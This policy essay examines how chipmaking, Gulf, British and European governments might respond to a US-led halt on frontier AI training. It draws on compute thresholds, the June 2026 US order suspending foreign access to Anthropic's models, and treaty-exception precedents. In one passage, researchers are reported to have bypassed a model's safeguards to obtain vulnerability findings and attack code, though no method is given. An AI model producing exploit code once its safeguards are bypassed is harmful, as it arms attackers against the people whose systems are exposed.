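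Both countries need American permission to buy the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and Humain. In July 2026 it loosened the rules for the UAE. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* describes the change as an upgrade of the country's export-control status, and the Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents it as a reward for Emirati help in the war with Iran. If a halt took the chips away, Abu Dhabi would feel it was losing a reward it had already earned.

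Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that G42 may buy the most advanced processors without limit, on the condition that it becomes an American company within nine months. Critics fear that the company could still rent computing power to China. If G42 becomes American, Washington will have a stronger legal hold over the largest AI campus outside the United States, and the Emirati government will find it harder to use the campus against the coalition's wishes.

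Even the chips authorised in 2025 could do a lot of forbidden training. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes for an H100, 35,000 chips would pass its upper threshold in less than nine hours, and the GB300 is faster. A run a hundred times that threshold would take about five weeks. A Gulf state could therefore defect before the giant campus is finished, though it would need engineers able to do the work.

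The Gulf states cannot rely on Washington to protect their investments, with or without a halt. On 20 November President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. Nvidia had said in October that its plans for the region had not changed despite the Iran conflict, according to Combs (2026) in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*. If Trump carried out his threat, the American partners in the Abu Dhabi campus would have reason to reconsider, and the UAE would have less to lose from a halt than it appears to have today.

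The Gulf states also have a financial stake in frontier AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund set up in 2024, bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Much of the value of these shares depends on future models, so a halt would hurt the investors even if no data centre in the Gulf ever trained a model, and they would gain if American enforcement proved lax. A Gulf government with large holdings might therefore be reluctant to report a suspicious American project.

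### Britain's frontier laboratory

Britain is home to Google DeepMind, a frontier developer founded in London in 2010 and still headquartered there. But Google's American parent, Alphabet, owns the company, and most of the profit from a stronger model would go to Alphabet's shareholders. Britain gets jobs, taxes, companies started by former employees, and some standing in the field.

A halt would put only some of those jobs at risk. DeepMind also works on narrow scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the usual terms of a halt would allow that work. Researchers on general-purpose models would have to change fields or leave. The British government could stop frontier research in London, but it would be unusually dependent on the United States to act in good faith and stop the same company from continuing in California.

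Britain's data-centre plans also depend on American companies. In September 2025 Microsoft announced $30 billion of investment in the country through 2028, and Google announced £5 billion over two years. The facilities could still serve users of existing models during a halt. Trump's threatened tax could endanger those not yet built sooner than any treaty would.

Britain might gain in one respect. Its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models for dangerous abilities. Much of its standing comes from the access frontier companies give it to new models. A halt would stop the supply of new models, but a coalition would need people who can tell whether a laboratory is hiding one. Few governments have a team with comparable experience, so Britain could reasonably ask for a large role in inspections in return for joining.

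### National models and the compute threshold

Several partners also fund their own models. In 2025 the Korean government chose five teams, from companies including LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to build domestic models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's best. Japan has subsidised computing for its developers since 2024 through its GENIAC programme. A state research institute in the UAE has produced the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia has ALLaM, a model built for Arabic. These governments want models that handle local languages well and that no foreign government can cut off, and some also hope to produce a company that can compete at the frontier.

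One might expect a halt at the frontier to leave these trailing projects alone. Under the MIRI draft it would not, because the ban begins at 10^24 operations, well below the frontier. Falcon 180B, which the Emirati institute released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

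6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24

The UAE had thus trained a model with nearly four times the compute limit two years before MIRI proposed it. The draft would allow 10^23 operations of further training, enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion more tokens of, say, Korean or Arabic text. A country could adapt an openly released foreign model to its own language this way, but it would have to give up building a large one from scratch.

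Negotiators could instead set the limit at the level of today's best models, so that nobody may go beyond them but anyone may catch up. Korea, Japan and the Gulf states would much prefer this, since their laboratories could close the gap while the American leaders stood still. It would also undermine the halt, because each country that caught up would have the staff and equipment to take the next step, leaving more coalition members capable of a dangerous defection. The low threshold is safer, but the followers would have to agree to stay behind permanently, and I expect this to be among the hardest terms to persuade them to accept.

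### What the governments have said

None of these partners has proposed a halt. Of the seven, only the UAE and the Netherlands were launch signatories of the September call for control of frontier AI, and signing did not require either to give up any business. The San Francisco Declaration, which the UAE, Japan, South Korea and Britain signed, does not slow AI development.

Commercial stakes only loosely explain which countries signed the September call. The two largest suppliers of memory and processors did not sign, but the Netherlands, which has an equally critical company, did. The UAE signed while it was buying as many chips as it could. Signing a text that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of what a government would do when its companies' orders fell.

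### Losses and the power to do damage

A supplier can wreck a halt by selling to a country that will train AI, even if it trains none itself. If Taiwan defected, TSMC could provide a rival with finished AI processors within months. Dutch chipmaking machines would take years to yield chips in a new factory, but they would give the buyer a lasting ability to make its own. Korean memory would remove a bottleneck for a country that can already make processors. Japanese equipment and materials matter almost as much, though American companies make substitutes for some of the equipment.

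These suppliers also depend on one another, which limits what any of them could do alone. TSMC needs ASML's machines and Japanese chemicals, and ASML needs light sources built in California. A supplier that defected alone could sell its stock and keep its factories going for a while, but would struggle to sustain production if the others cut it off. Two or three suppliers defecting together would be far more dangerous.

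The table ranks the partners from 1 (most) to 7 (least). The loss ranking assumes that inference continues and compares each partner's loss with the size of its economy. Over a full year, Korea's semiconductor exports at November's level would equal more than a third of its economy, TSMC's high-performance computing revenue about an eighth of Taiwan's, and ASML's sales roughly 4 percent of the Dutch economy. These figures are gross sales, so they overstate the income that stays in each country. The other places in the loss ranking and the entire damage ranking are judgements.

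| Partner | Main loss | Loss | Damage from defection | What a defector could offer or do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Memory sales and high prices | 1 | 3 | Sell HBM to a rival |
| Taiwan | Orders for AI processors | 2 | 1 | Sell finished processors to a rival |
| Netherlands | Orders for new lithography machines | 3 | 2 | Equip a rival's chip factories |
| UAE | Unbuilt campus, shares in AI companies | 4 | 5 | Host forbidden training |
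| Japan | Equipment orders, Rapidus | 5 | 4 | Sell equipment and materials to a rival |
| Saudi Arabia | Planned data centres | 6 | 7 | Host forbidden training later, once it has more chips |
| Britain | Frontier research jobs, planned data centres | 7 | 6 | Shelter researchers and their work |

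## European digital sovereignty and restraint led by Washington

The European Union (EU) has spent 2026 trying to depend less on American technology. Under an American-led halt, it would have to rely on American good faith as well. The EU's 27 members include the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, and France, home of Mistral, Europe's best-placed developer of general-purpose models. In June, a US government order to one American company cut Europeans off from two of the world's most capable models, which showed how quickly Washington could act alone.

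### What sovereignty means in Brussels

European institutions use "digital sovereignty" and "technological sovereignty" almost interchangeably, but their definitions differ. The *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, which all member states adopted in November 2025 (Council of the European Union, 2025), describes an ability to act autonomously and choose one's own solutions, while working with foreign partners where possible. The European Parliament's resolution *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, which passed by 471 votes to 68 in January 2026, put more weight on avoiding reliance on foreign companies.

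The European Commission went further in June. In *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (European Commission, 2026), it defined sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies and resist foreign interference, though it rejected isolation and protectionism. A government that wants to develop and control frontier AI itself would give up part of that goal by agreeing to a halt, even if it thought the halt wise, whereas one that mainly wants freedom of choice could agree without giving up its goal.

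Digital sovereignty is urgent because the EU relies on foreign providers for over 80 percent of its digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Commission. The Commission also reports that European companies' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold more than 70 percent.

### The programmes and their money

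On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed two laws, which need the agreement of Parliament and the member states. The Chips Act 2.0 would support the design and manufacture of chips in Europe and is intended to create demand for them. The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also sort cloud services into four levels by how well they are protected from foreign control, and public bodies would have to work out which level each of their uses needs.

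The Commission put the investment needed at €422 billion: €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for other cloud and AI projects and €2 billion for open-source software. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these are mostly targets for public and private spending combined. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commission had not settled how to finance them, and that only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and argued that the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

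AI gigafactories matter most for a halt because they are meant partly to train frontier models. Each would have computing power equal to that of at least 75,000 advanced AI processors. Even if those processors were no faster than Nvidia's H100, one gigafactory would pass the upper threshold in the MIRI draft in under four hours.

EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July. It forecast more than €20 billion of private investment in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the public contribution is €10 billion and that 18 countries are part of the joint purchase. Most of the public money is due to come from the EU budget that begins in 2028.

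The timetable has already slipped. Bids were originally due on 12 November. A week before, EuroHPC gave bidders for the smaller projects until 4 February 2027 because some governments still had to complete their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the larger projects passed on 3 December. Winners would have 18 months to start operating, so most of the gigafactories would still be under construction if a halt were agreed in 2027.

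A halt would affect Mistral sooner. Nolan reported in June that the company was in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, although its models trailed the American ones. Its shareholders include Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, and ASML, which became the largest in 2025 by investing €1.3 billion. The Dutch company therefore has an interest in European models as well as in chip factories.

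Under the MIRI threshold, Mistral could keep selling its existing models but could not train another large one to current standards. Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, has 123 billion parameters, and a model of that size would reach the limit after training on about 1.4 trillion tokens, less than half of what Falcon 180B used.

### Whether a halt would help Europe catch up

A halt would keep Europe behind American companies while it lasted, but it would also stop those companies from pulling further ahead. Which effect matters more depends on whether Europe is catching up or falling further behind.

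Suppose, for illustration, that the best European model trails the best American one by 12 months. If Europe falls three more months behind each year, it would be 24 months behind after four more years of racing, while a four-year halt would hold the gap at 12. If Europe instead gains three months each year, it would catch up after four years, and the halt would prevent that.

Judging by spending, Europe is probably losing ground. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, noted that Meta alone would invest $125 billion in 2026, yet its models still did not match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's investment is more than three times the amount expected for all seven gigafactories over several years. Spending is an imperfect guide, since better methods can make up for fewer chips, but a European government that cared only about the gap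 would probably gain from a halt.

Europe would still have to buy access to the best models from American companies. Those models would stay in daily use, perhaps for decades, with nothing stronger to replace them. European hospitals, banks and ministries would need to trust that the US government would not cut them off.

### The earlier dispute over Mythos

That trust was already weak by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company limited it to Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations, mostly American, used the model to fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them.

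The European Commission asked Anthropic for access to Mythos for weeks and met with the company four or five times without getting it, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). OpenAI offered European authorities its own cybersecurity model. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, so Anthropic was not the only obstacle. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, offered a less political explanation: Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record as a tester, and the EU's AI Office did not yet have one.

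Thirty members of the European Parliament demanded access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that the Commission warned it would use its legal powers if necessary once they took effect in August. Anthropic then offered ENISA access, but an ENISA source told Agence Europe, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that this was not yet confirmed. The two sides were still discussing how to keep the model secure. Several later accounts nevertheless treat the offer as a completed deal that Washington took away.

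### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It described these events in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

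Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of his letter, adds that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic complained that the letter did not detail the concern.

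The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the danger was small because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

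Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, where there is an unacceptable risk that goods or technology will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

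Both stretched the law. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

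The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all American, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the US government early access to future models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power, though it has not described these promises as a formal condition of the withdrawal.

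ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, five months after the original announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A five-month negotiation over access to one model would be much too slow if allies had to verify a halt.

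Unlike a halt, the June order stopped people from using models but left American companies free to train new ones. It nearly slowed Anthropic by accident because, as Shamir observes, many of the people who build its models are foreign nationals. Even so, the order was a poor introduction to American restraint for European governments, because Washington acted overnight without consulting them and restored access for its own organisations first.

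### How European politicians responded

Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the cut-off to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and Bruno Retailleau, another candidate, warned that others could unplug a dependent country overnight. European politicians have strong reasons to talk this way before an election, but officials who were not facing one said much the same.

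The practical damage was small. Shamir judged that Europe could manage without the two models for a while, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and openly released models could do most of the same work. The exception was cyberdefence, where having a weaker model than an attacker has matters more.

The political damage could last longer. Cameron Kerry was acting US Commerce Secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance. Kerry (2026), *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls that the United States responded by declassifying documents and adding safeguards for foreigners, but European distrust endured, and the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements on transferring data to America. If that precedent holds, lifting the June order will not have repaired much of the damage.

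### Build, bargain or write the rules together

Many European politicians concluded that Europe must build its own frontier models. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, called for this after the cut-off, though she also argued that Europe was better off without Fable and Mythos because of their security risks. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

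Europe would still depend on American hardware if it built its own models. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. Washington can refuse chip licences as well as switch off models, so it could slow a European project whether or not Europe had joined a halt, at least until Europe had enough chips in place. Spending on catching up also gives European governments more to lose by stopping.

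Shamir recommends that Europe build and bargain at the same time. American companies are short of computing power, so Europe could host their data centres and become too useful to cut off. It could also act together with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply the chips, and with Britain, which tests the models. But the June order applied to people and companies wherever the machines stood, so a data centre in Sweden running Fable 5 would have had to stop like the others. Hosting would make another cut-off more damaging to American companies, but Washington would still decide whether to impose one.

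At the G7 summit in France, Lutnick offered "trusted partners" privileged access. CEPA warns that Washington could grant or withdraw it at will. A halt might make a firmer guarantee possible, because the United States would have no newer model to hold back. The surest guarantee would be a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) in a European facility. American companies would resist this, because thieves could steal the weights and remove the safeguards, and Europe could use the weights as the starting point for training that the halt forbids.

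Other writers want joint control over the rules. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a coalition of the countries that control the AI supply chain, with common standards for access and safety, and a transatlantic forum to settle disputes over export controls. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) favours cooperation among middle powers and points out that blocking a model just before release does nothing to slow frontier development. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Nolan, doubts that Europe should race at all if the gap is only a few percentage points. None of them calls for a halt, but their arguments give a European government a reason to accept one if it could vote on the thresholds and send inspectors to California.

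### Signing Pax Silica during the cut-off

The Commission joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, while both models were still closed to Europeans. National ambassadors had approved the step on 3 June, the same day the Commission published its sovereignty package and nine days before the order, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). A senior official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign, as Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026) reported. The EU kept to its decision after the cut-off, but because it had made that decision earlier, the timing does not clearly show that European anger was shallow.

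The EU evidently still wanted American chips, which weighs against the view that Europe is ready to go its own way. The Commission planned to seek confirmation that Europe would get advanced semiconductors without export restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*. That fits a strategy of building European models with American hardware, but also one of bargaining. If the Commission tried to trade its signature for guaranteed access to models, it had gained little by the end of June.

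The EU's terms for joining are most relevant to a halt. The Commission insisted that the non-binding declaration left the EU free to regulate as it liked. A few days later, Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. So the EU was willing to join Washington as long as it gave up no authority, but a halt would require it to give up a good deal.

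More hopefully, the Commission signed the September call for control of frontier AI, which suggests that Brussels may accept binding rules it helps to write. The United States would find it hard to share the power to write them, and the MIRI draft would not give Europe an equal say.

### Who could promise a halt for Europe

Even if Brussels wanted a halt, it could not promise a complete one, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The treaties do give the EU power over trade and the internal market, where it can usually pass laws with the support of Parliament and a qualified majority of governments (at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population).

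| Part of a halt | Who decides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping new models off the market | The EU, under the AI Act | A company could train a model and not sell it |
| Stopping civilian training | The EU, probably through a new law | Governments could claim a national security exemption |
| Stopping military or intelligence training | Each government | The EU has no authority over it |
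| Controlling exports of chips and machines | The EU sets a common list, governments grant licences | National authorities may apply the rules differently |
| Paying compensation | The EU budget or national budgets | Any government can block the EU's long-term budget |

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, would be of limited help to the Commission in enforcing a halt. It places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, which a halt would have to stop. The AI Office began enforcing these rules in August with 36 people, according to The Next Web.

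A treaty that covered both trade and national security would probably have to be signed by the EU and all its members and then ratified by each country. The EU's trade agreement with Canada went through this process. The Belgian region of Wallonia delayed the signing in 2016, and years later several national parliaments had still not ratified the agreement, although most of it had applied provisionally since 2017. Provisional application could also bring a halt's trade rules into force early, but it would not cover military laboratories, and the MIRI draft allows only 120 days for declaring every large cluster of chips.

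The Euratom treaty offers a partial precedent. Commission inspectors check civil nuclear material across the EU but not material that France sets aside for defence. This division works because moving uranium into a weapons programme takes time and leaves traces, but an operator could switch a cluster of AI chips from civilian to military work in an afternoon.

Unlike most alliances, the EU has a court that could enforce the parts of a halt written into EU law. If a member state allowed forbidden civilian training, the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Such cases often take years, though, and the court has almost no jurisdiction over foreign and security policy.

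If Washington tried to avoid all this by signing up willing governments one at a time, the halt might cover only part of the EU. It would then be easy to evade, because companies, engineers and most goods move freely across the EU's internal borders. If Germany joined and France did not, a laboratory in Munich could move its researchers to Paris within weeks. Pax Silica produced a similar split, with several governments moving ahead on their own while France and others questioned its effect on European export controls and investment screening. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* lists Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among the supporters. France has Mistral, a nuclear arsenal and a long habit of strategic independence. A halt coalition would need its signature separately from the Commission's, since the Commission signed the September call and France did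 not.

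## Exceptions for national industries

A member that dislikes part of a halt can ask its allies for an exception instead of breaking the agreement. If they agree, one of its companies can lawfully continue training, which is as dangerous as training in secret. Governments have sought exceptions from a Cold War embargo, a ban on an ozone-destroying pesticide and the rules for nuclear exports. The United States, which would also lead the halt, was the main applicant each time.

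### How CoCom worked

From 1950 to 1994, Western allies restricted sales to communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). By the 1970s its fifteen members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They had no treaty and no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that a written understanding had ever existed. Members also said little about CoCom in public. In 1978 a British minister told Parliament that the understanding itself forbade members to disclose exactly which countries it covered (Hansard, 1978). Raanan (1991), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, nevertheless considers CoCom a binding treaty in practice, because pressure from other members, especially the United States, made most governments comply.

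CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which held civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members had agreed to get permission before selling the most sensitive of these. They could sell others in limited quantities, and a third group freely as long as they monitored how the buyer used the goods. The members revised the lists every few years, and the number of embargoed items fell from 270 in 1951 to 149 in 1976. A government that wanted a lasting exception for an industry could therefore try to have that industry's products removed from the list.

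All CoCom decisions had to be unanimous. Each government then wrote the control lists into its own law and policed its own exporters, and the laws differed considerably. The Office of Technology Assessment's companion chapter, *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies* (1979), describes a West German law that presumed exports to be unrestricted. The German parliament could cancel a new control within four months, and a company could sue if it thought the refusal of an export license had nothing to do with national security. France had no statute that set out its licensing rules.

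### An exception request, step by step

1. A company applied to its own government. In West Germany a federal office in Frankfurt decided 30 to 40 percent of applications itself. It passed the rest to the economics ministry, which consulted the foreign and defence ministries on whether to take the case to CoCom.
2. The government sent the case to Paris, where delegates met every week, and the other capitals studied it. In Washington five departments had to agree, with advice from the Central Intelligence Agency.
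3. Members had 18 days to answer. They then got another two weeks automatically, and further weekly extensions if the applicant allowed them.
4. The delegates judged whether the buyer could divert the goods to a significant military use. They could ask for changes to the sale, or for visits to the site afterwards. A single objection blocked the request.
5. If nobody objected, CoCom recommended approval and the applicant's government issued the licence.

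A government that lost could still invoke its "national interest" and go ahead, but this happened only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from CoCom, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. For less advanced goods on the list, members could sell first and report later. *Export Controls* (1979), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), put these sales at about $100 million a year, half the value of the formal exceptions. Members' reports arrived 18 months late on average, and American officials barely looked at them.

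The Office of Technology Assessment gives these counts for four years. The requests missing from the last three columns were pending or withdrawn.

| Year | All requests | American requests | Approved | Refused | American requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 0 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 0 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 0 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 0 |

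The table separates only the United States from the other members. According to a presidential report in the House Committee on International Relations' *Export Administration Act* (1978), the United States received more approvals in 1977 than any other country, but West Germany's were worth more, at $64 million compared with $55 million for the United States. Approvals for all members were worth $214 million.

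The United States asked for exceptions so often because it led the world in computers, which made up 63 percent of the value of exceptions approved that year. It also pressed hardest for a strict embargo, and its allies accused it of hypocrisy. Under a halt, American AI companies would be in the same position as those computer makers. They have the most advanced models, so they would have the most work to seek exceptions for.

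CoCom refused 101 requests in these four years and none of them was American, which is more troubling for a halt. In 1977 the United States raised objections in 30 of the 31 refused cases. The explanation is partly innocent, since the United States had a longer national list than its allies and screened its own exporters' cases before sending them to Paris. But the allies hardly ever vetoed requests from the United States, which led CoCom, and an American-led halt would depend on their willingness to do so.

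Slow answers also made allies suspicious. In the first half of 1977 the United States decided only 41 of 202 requests by the first discussion date, according to GAO. Some allies thought Washington was delaying their companies to help its own, although by then more blamed its bureaucracy. In 1978 President Carter refused to let an American company sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS because he objected to trials of Soviet dissidents. The British and West German governments discouraged their own companies from bidding. A French group won the $20 million contract, and then Carter reversed his decision. Cases like this give a government some reason to ask for an exception before its allies do.

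CoCom also tightened or loosened its exceptions as politics changed. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, members stopped granting exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union. In 1985, according to the National Academies, they agreed to handle requests for sales to China faster.

### Strawberries and the ozone layer

Farmers use methyl bromide, a gas that destroys ozone, to kill soil pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes or peppers. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, developed countries agreed to stop producing and importing the gas from 2005, except for quarantine treatment and "critical uses". Growers who want a critical-use exemption apply to their government, which nominates the use. A technical panel then checks whether a feasible alternative exists, and the parties to the treaty approve a tonnage, normally for one year.

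The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Other Regulatory Information* puts the 1991 US baseline at 25,528 tonnes. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States obtained exemptions for about 9,550 tonnes, which was 37 percent of the baseline and around 60 percent of the total the parties allowed. New production and imports could supply up to 30 percent of the baseline, the same ceiling as in the two years before the ban, and stocks supplied the rest. The agency released the last 611 tonnes with three weeks of 2005 left (EPA, 2005).

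American agribusiness had asked for these exemptions and some other parties resisted them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) lists a further round of exemptions from July 2005. The United States received 437 tonnes of methyl bromide for field peppers alone, while Australia, Canada and Japan together received 93 tonnes for all their uses on the list.

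These exemptions shrank over time. The American exemption was about 235 tonnes in 2016, its last year. A few remained in other countries, and Canada obtained one for 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Yearly renewal probably helped, because growers had to keep showing that the alternatives were inadequate. Quarantine use, which has no quantity limit, stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide through the 2010s.

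An AI halt could also require exemptions to be renewed yearly, but they might not decline as they did for methyl bromide. Researchers and growers found substitutes for methyl bromide, so fewer growers needed exemptions over time. Better training methods would let an AI company do more with each exempted training run, which would make exemptions more valuable each year.

### A waiver for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, coordinates its members' nuclear exports. From 1992 its members would supply a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if that country accepted safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on all its nuclear facilities. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not accept this condition.

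President George W. Bush wanted India as a strategic partner, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. Under a deal the two governments negotiated from 2005, India would open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and keep the other 8, along with its weapons facilities, closed. The United States then asked the group to waive its rule. The group had 45 members in 2008 and decided by consensus, so any member could have blocked the deal. In August, members proposed about 50 amendments, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those holding out. The United States tried again two weeks later, India repeated its voluntary promise not to test, and the group granted the waiver on 6 September.

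France, Russia and Kazakhstan soon sold India uranium, but a decade later no American company had built a reactor there. China went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, which had no waiver, and argued that an older agreement covered them. The vote is more worrying for a halt, because each small member had a veto and gave it up within weeks when the strongest member persisted. Washington could press a halt coalition in the same way to exempt a partner such as the UAE, having already granted chip licences for the unfinished AI campus there.

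### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

European governments have already argued over AI rules with particular companies in mind. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add binding duties for developers of general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act. In November, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy opposed them. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers instead follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first.

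France had Mistral in mind, which was then seven months old. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company, held shares in it and lobbied against binding rules. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced more than $500 million in funding with backing from Bosch and SAP. Italy had no developer of similar standing. The three governments argued that the EU should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying technology. This was a serious argument, since the risk often depends on the use, but it also suited both companies.

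They got part of what they wanted. The final Act has two levels of duty:

- Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly can skip much of the documentation.
- Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

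In December 2023 the higher level covered GPT-4 and perhaps one other model, neither of them European. Outside estimates put Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so Mistral had reached the higher level a year before the duties took effect. By then it had also accepted an investment from Microsoft, which embarrassed those who had defended it as Europe's independent alternative. Aleph Alpha, the other company for whose sake governments had delayed the law, turned away from building frontier models in 2024.

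The duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to meet the duties, while Meta refused. The duties concern paperwork and testing, and don't oblige anyone to stop training. Three large governments still resisted them hard, and would probably resist a ban much harder.

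### The exceptions a halt would invite

CoCom approved 96 percent of the requests for exceptions it decided in 1977 and still functioned, because the approved sales came to less than 1 percent of its members' exports to the communist countries and one more computer made little difference. A halt could safely allow far fewer exceptions, since a single large training run could produce the kind of system the halt is meant to prevent.

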